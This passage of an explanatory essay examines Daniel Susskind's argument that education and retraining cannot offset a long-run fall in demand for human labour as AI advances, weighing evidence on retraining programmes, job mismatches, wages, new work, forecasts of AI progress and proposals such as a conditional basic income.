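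The US Department of Labor commissioned a randomised evaluation of training vouchers. Between 2011 and 2013, job centres offered some people careers advice and money for training, and offered others only the advice. The money did not raise earnings over the next 30 months.

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) reach a more hopeful result in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*. They compared people in about 108,000 spells of training in the same federal system, from 2012 to 2023, with similar people who received only job-search help. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that many of the trainees came from occupations that AI could largely take over, such as customer service, cashier work and office administration. Trainees from the more exposed occupations later earned about $1,470 a quarter more than their counterparts, a gain of roughly 15 per cent relative to the $10,000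 or so a quarter that people in the study had earned before training.

This was not a randomised trial, and caseworkers may have sent the most promising people for training. Hyman and colleagues also left out anyone who went a whole quarter without earnings, so their figure doesn't measure whether training helps people find a job. They followed people for only three quarters after training, so they couldn't tell whether the gain lasted. If it did, it would pay for even a $35,000 course in about six years.

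People who trained for work that was highly exposed to AI gained less, about $1,040 a quarter. In a revised version with data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues find that the gain for workers from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 by 2022–24, mainly because they moved into less exposed work. These findings are slightly at odds with Susskind's view that people should spend a third of their time in education on AI, although training for an office job that AI might take over is not the same as learning to use AI well.

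In the original study, the gains came mostly from the most recent years, when staff shortages were worst. The voucher trial began when American unemployment was still high after the financial crisis, which may be one reason it showed no benefit. Retraining seems to help when employers have vacancies they can't fill, which is when Susskind recommends it.

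## Why does he think education cannot make up for a falling demand for labour?

Even when employers have vacancies, a course does little for people who live too far from the jobs or don't want them. Susskind thinks that later in the century there may be too few vacancies.

### Vacancies that courses don't fill

American cities of more than a million people account for about 72 per cent of the country's job growth since the financial crisis, according to Susskind's February lecture. Areas of 50,000 to 250,000 people account for less than 6 per cent. In Britain, employment is still low around the old coalfields. Governments have tried to bring jobs to places like these, but Susskind finds little evidence that this works. The alternative is to help people leave, which Tim Leunig and James Swaffield recommended in a pamphlet for the think tank Policy Exchange. David Cameron, then Conservative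 leader, called the idea "insane".

Moving has also become less worthwhile for people without much education. In the 1950s both high-skilled and low-skilled Americans earned more in densely populated places, but by about 2015 only the high-skilled did. Education might therefore help with the mismatch of place more than Susskind allows, because it gives people a reason to move. In the 2020 book, Susskind notes that half of American graduates have left the state they were born in by the age of 30, compared with 17 per cent of high-school dropouts. Some of those graduates would no doubt have moved anyway, and a 50-year-old with a mortgage may not move even if she retrains well.

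Susskind's longest example of a mismatch of identity is South Korea, where almost 60 per cent of unemployed people had degrees in 2024, about twice the American share. He thinks these graduates are holding out for better pay, status and security. But about 70 per cent of young Korean adults have a college or university qualification, which means many unemployed people would be graduates whatever their attitudes. If he is right about their reasons, though, more education could make the problem worse by increasing the number of people who expect a graduate job.

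He also suggests that some American men who lose factory jobs would rather not work than take jobs that women mostly do, such as nursing. One study he cites looked at how to attract men to such work. Telling them that many men already did the work made no difference to whether they applied. Leading them to expect a bigger reward for ability brought in more men and better applicants. The study didn't involve training, but schools could offer similar information in careers lessons, so education could help a little here too.

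### Can everyone retrain?

Susskind makes a bleaker claim in the education chapter of his 2020 book, quoted in a blogger's guide, *Daniel Susskind A World Without Work (2020) Summary of Key Arguments* (2020). "Some people may cease to be of economic value," he writes, because they can't use the skills they have and are "unable to re-educate themselves to gain other useful skills".

The word "may" marks this as a possibility, and he doesn't say how many people he has in mind. He also writes that even the best existing education systems can't give most workers the literacy, numeracy and problem-solving skills to compete with machines. That is a criticism of schools as they were in 2020, and it doesn't show that anyone is incapable of learning. In February he added that countries struggle to get more than 90 per cent of people through secondary school, or more than half through university. South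 Korea's record suggests that the university limit isn't fixed, though that record includes shorter college courses.

People also fail to retrain for reasons unrelated to ability. The course may be bad, or they may be unable to afford a year without pay. A safer version of Susskind's claim would be that some people can't retrain at a price that they or their government would pay. Even if everyone were teachable, that would still seriously limit what education can do about frictional unemployment.

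### Why he expects demand to fall

Susskind's argument about structural unemployment starts from what he calls task encroachment, the gradual spread of machines into tasks that people used to do. Economists once expected it to stop at tasks whose rules nobody could write down, such as recognising skin cancer. Susskind explains in his interview with Fitch that it continued because machines can do such tasks without following the rules people use. A system from Stanford, for example, looks for similarities between a mark on the skin and 129,450 earlier cases. The difficulty of explaining human judgement is therefore a poor guide to what machines will be able to do next.

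Machines displace people from the tasks they take over, but until now the complementing force, which raises demand for people's work on other tasks, has made up for this loss. Susskind expects that force to weaken because it helps workers only while they remain better placed than machines to do the extra work.

Satellite navigation makes taxi drivers more productive, but only until the car drives itself. Technology also makes countries richer, and richer people buy more, but machines may produce what they buy. British farms now produce about five times as much as in 1860 with a tenth of the workers. British factories produce two and a half times as much as in 1948 with 40 per cent of the workers. People also buy new things. Nobody in the 1780s could have imagined the National Health Service, now one of the largest employers in the world. Susskind accepts that future products may be just as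 hard to imagine today, but he sees no guarantee that people, rather than machines, will make them.

Farming and manufacturing grew while employing fewer people, but the workers who left found jobs elsewhere, often in offices. These examples therefore don't show that a whole economy can grow while employing fewer people. Susskind worries that other work will eventually run short, in what he calls "a withering in the demand for the work of human beings".

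### Eighty jobs for a hundred workers

Suppose that 100 people want work and employers offer 80 well-paid jobs, but only 60 people have the skills for them. Sixty people work, 20 jobs stay vacant and 40 people are unemployed. If a college trains 20 of the unemployed, they fill the vacancies. If it then trains the other 20, there are still only 80 jobs. In symbols:

E = min(T, J)

While there are more well-paid jobs than people with the right skills, each person who trains adds one to the number in well-paid work. Once there are as many skilled people as jobs, further training may change who holds the jobs, but not how many people do. If machines then take over enough tasks to cut the number of well-paid jobs from 80 to 50, 30 people lose their jobs even though all of them have the right skills.

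This assumes that J doesn't depend on T, which isn't strictly true. People with more skills may start businesses, attract employers to a town, or earn and spend more. If every four people trained beyond the first 80 led to one more job, training the last 20 would raise the number of jobs to 85. Training could close the whole gap only if each extra trained person led to one extra job, and if people were better or cheaper than machines at those jobs too. Susskind similarly argues in his 2020 book that education would have to keep creating demand to make up for the jobs that technology removes.

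Wages could also fall. Employers who want 80 workers at $25 an hour might want all 100 at $12. *What Will Remain for People to Do*, Susskind's essay on work after AGI, gives a reason to expect something like this. Robots can already fold laundry more productively than people, but they cost so much that it makes sense to employ a cleaner. Low wages can therefore delay automation for a long time, even when the machine is better. But Susskind defines structural unemployment as a lack of *well-paid* jobs, so by his definition it could exist in a country where everybody works. "Unemployment" is a misleading name for that, and official unemployment figures might not show it.

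Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, works out where wages might end up if AGI could do all economically valuable work. Wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to reproduce what the worker does, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Workers might still live well, because even a tiny share of an enormous economy could be large. Training might also raise one person's pay above another's if her work took more computing power to reproduce. But the value of computing power, which schools cannot influence, would set the general level of wages.

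Economists disagree about how wages would change as automation advances. In *What Will Remain for People to Do*, Susskind cites models of his own in which wages fall to zero as people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks. He admits that a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo can produce a better outcome for workers if the economy keeps creating tasks to which people are relatively well suited.

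### Will new work appear?

The economy has created such tasks in the past. David Autor and his colleagues have estimated that about 60 per cent of Americans working in 2018 did kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. But Susskind gives a much less encouraging figure for new industries, which is that those that first appeared in the twenty-first century accounted for only half a per cent of American employment by the end of its first decade.

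Both figures can be right. Autor and his colleagues included new jobs in old industries, and they covered 78 years rather than ten. A hospital belongs to an old industry but employs many people in new jobs, so Susskind's figure leaves out most new work. Another of their results would support him better. Since about 1980, automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly than before, while inventions that help workers have not raised it any more strongly.

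Autor himself now takes the possibility of a shortage of work seriously. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay in a collection Susskind co-edited, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that AI could end the scarcity of labour. They think this would pose serious problems for the distribution of income, the organisation of society and the stability of democracy.

The employment figures don't yet show whether that is happening. Murnane calls the evidence mixed, and for the occupations that are growing he cites a September 2026 *Economist* article about an "AI jobs boom". Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, also finds the data mixed, despite the fall in young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI. Mixed figures are as consistent with Susskind's view as with the view of economists who think the jobs will last.

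Vacancies might be a better test. If the problem became structural, vacancies would become scarce while well-trained people stayed out of work. A recession has the same effect for a year or two, so economists would have to see this last much longer before blaming technology.

Another reply is that companies can choose to build AI that works with people. Murnane reports that Autor and James Manyika, a Google executive, argue that AI designed this way will produce better results in many jobs than AI designed to replace people. Susskind answers with the example of chess. After the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov placed his hopes in teams of a person and a machine, and in a 2005 tournament such teams beat even the strongest computers. But in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in a day and then played the best existing chess program a hundred times without losing,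 which made it hard to see what a human partner could add.

Chess is unusually easy for a machine because the rules never change, the result of a game is always clear, and a computer can practise against itself millions of times. Few jobs are like that, so partnerships between people and AI could last much longer in an office than they did in chess. But Susskind is right that a partnership lasts only as long as the person contributes something. Better design and education can extend that time, but neither can guarantee that it won't end.

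### Wanting a human being

Chess also gives Susskind some hope for human work. The game is hugely popular, even though no human can now beat the best computers. In *What Will Remain for People to Do*, he argues that people often care how something is done as well as how it turns out. They watch chess to see what a person can achieve. A dying person may want a nurse who can feel their suffering, which today's machines can at most recognise. And some people think it would be wrong for a machine to sentence a criminal, even if the sentence were fair.

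Susskind's expectation that AGI would make jobs such as care and nursing more valuable rests on the same idea. In a passage of the new book that Murnane quotes, he says that involving a human being is something AI will "never be able to do". That "never" is surprising from someone who rejects the idea of future-proof skills, though it isn't strictly a contradiction, because being human isn't a skill and no machine can learn it. But parents who steer a child towards nursing for this reason are betting on what patients will want, which can be as hard to predict as what machines will be able to do.

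Susskind's own essay is more cautious than that passage from the book. He writes there that few people would always insist on a human doctor if a machine's diagnoses became good enough, and that listeners might even come to prefer music by AI. He also told Fitch about Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, a simple program, to parody a psychoanalyst. Weizenbaum's secretary knew it was a bit of a joke, but after a few questions she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone.

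Even if patients keep wanting human nurses, nursing may not pay well, because every applicant is human and so being human isn't scarce. According to *Daniel Susskind A World Without Work (2020) Summary of Key Arguments*, Susskind expected in the 2020 book that displaced workers would crowd into the jobs still within their reach and push down pay, quality and status. Nurses have some protection because they need years of training. Education would still be valuable to the people who got those jobs, but it would not create jobs for everyone else.

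### How soon?

In February Susskind said that the problem would be mainly frictional for "the next five to ten years", or until between 2031 and 2036. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress in AI. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the group says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It also sees a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028, over a year before students who began a three-year degree this autumn will graduate in 2029.

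Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect AI to improve quickly, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) they argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They could be right even if the AI Futures Project is right about the technology. For example, AI might be better than any accountant by 2028, but firms might still employ most of their accountants in 2035 because of regulation, habit or clients who want a person to hold responsible.

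Task encroachment mainly concerns what machines can do, but Susskind has long accepted that employers adopt them at different speeds. In his 2020 book he listed low wages, regulation and culture among the reasons. If Kapoor and his colleagues are right, Susskind's guess of five to ten years of mainly frictional unemployment is reasonable and may even be too short. He gives little argument for the figure, but a two-year course for an adult might be worthwhile even if he is wrong by several years.

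### Beyond education

Susskind told Fitch that mass education is a way of sharing out wealth, because it spreads valuable skills beyond a privileged few. If those skills lose their value, spreading them more widely won't give people much to live on. He therefore wants the state to share out income and other kinds of wealth too. It would tax capital, large companies and the workers whose pay held up. A citizens' wealth fund, like those in Norway and Alaska, could own valuable assets on everyone's behalf.

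He would pay people a basic income on condition that they did something useful for their community. He thinks other people would resent paying for it without that condition. About 15 million people in Britain already volunteer regularly, and he cites an estimate that their work is worth £50 billion a year. He also wants new ways to limit the political power of technology companies, since competition law deals only with their economic power. Governments would also need leisure policies to help people find meaning outside paid work. Britain already has a few, such as free entry to its best museums.

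Inside Higher Ed found Susskind's case for the conditional basic income too brief to answer likely objections. One obvious objection is that somebody would have to decide which activities count and what happens to a person who refuses to do any of them. If the state withdrew the income, that person would have nothing to live on and no job to turn to, but if it kept paying, the income would effectively be unconditional.

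Anthony Seldon, who reviewed Susskind's 2020 book in the *New Statesman*, thought it did not adequately address what would replace the dignity of work. Seldon expects education to be fundamental to a meaningful life without work, and Susskind has some sympathy with that view. He told Fitch that Agesilaus, a king of Sparta, said education should teach children the skills they will need when they grow up. Susskind said that in a world with less work, those skills might be very different from the ones employers want today, and he wasn't sure anyone had a good answer about what they would be.
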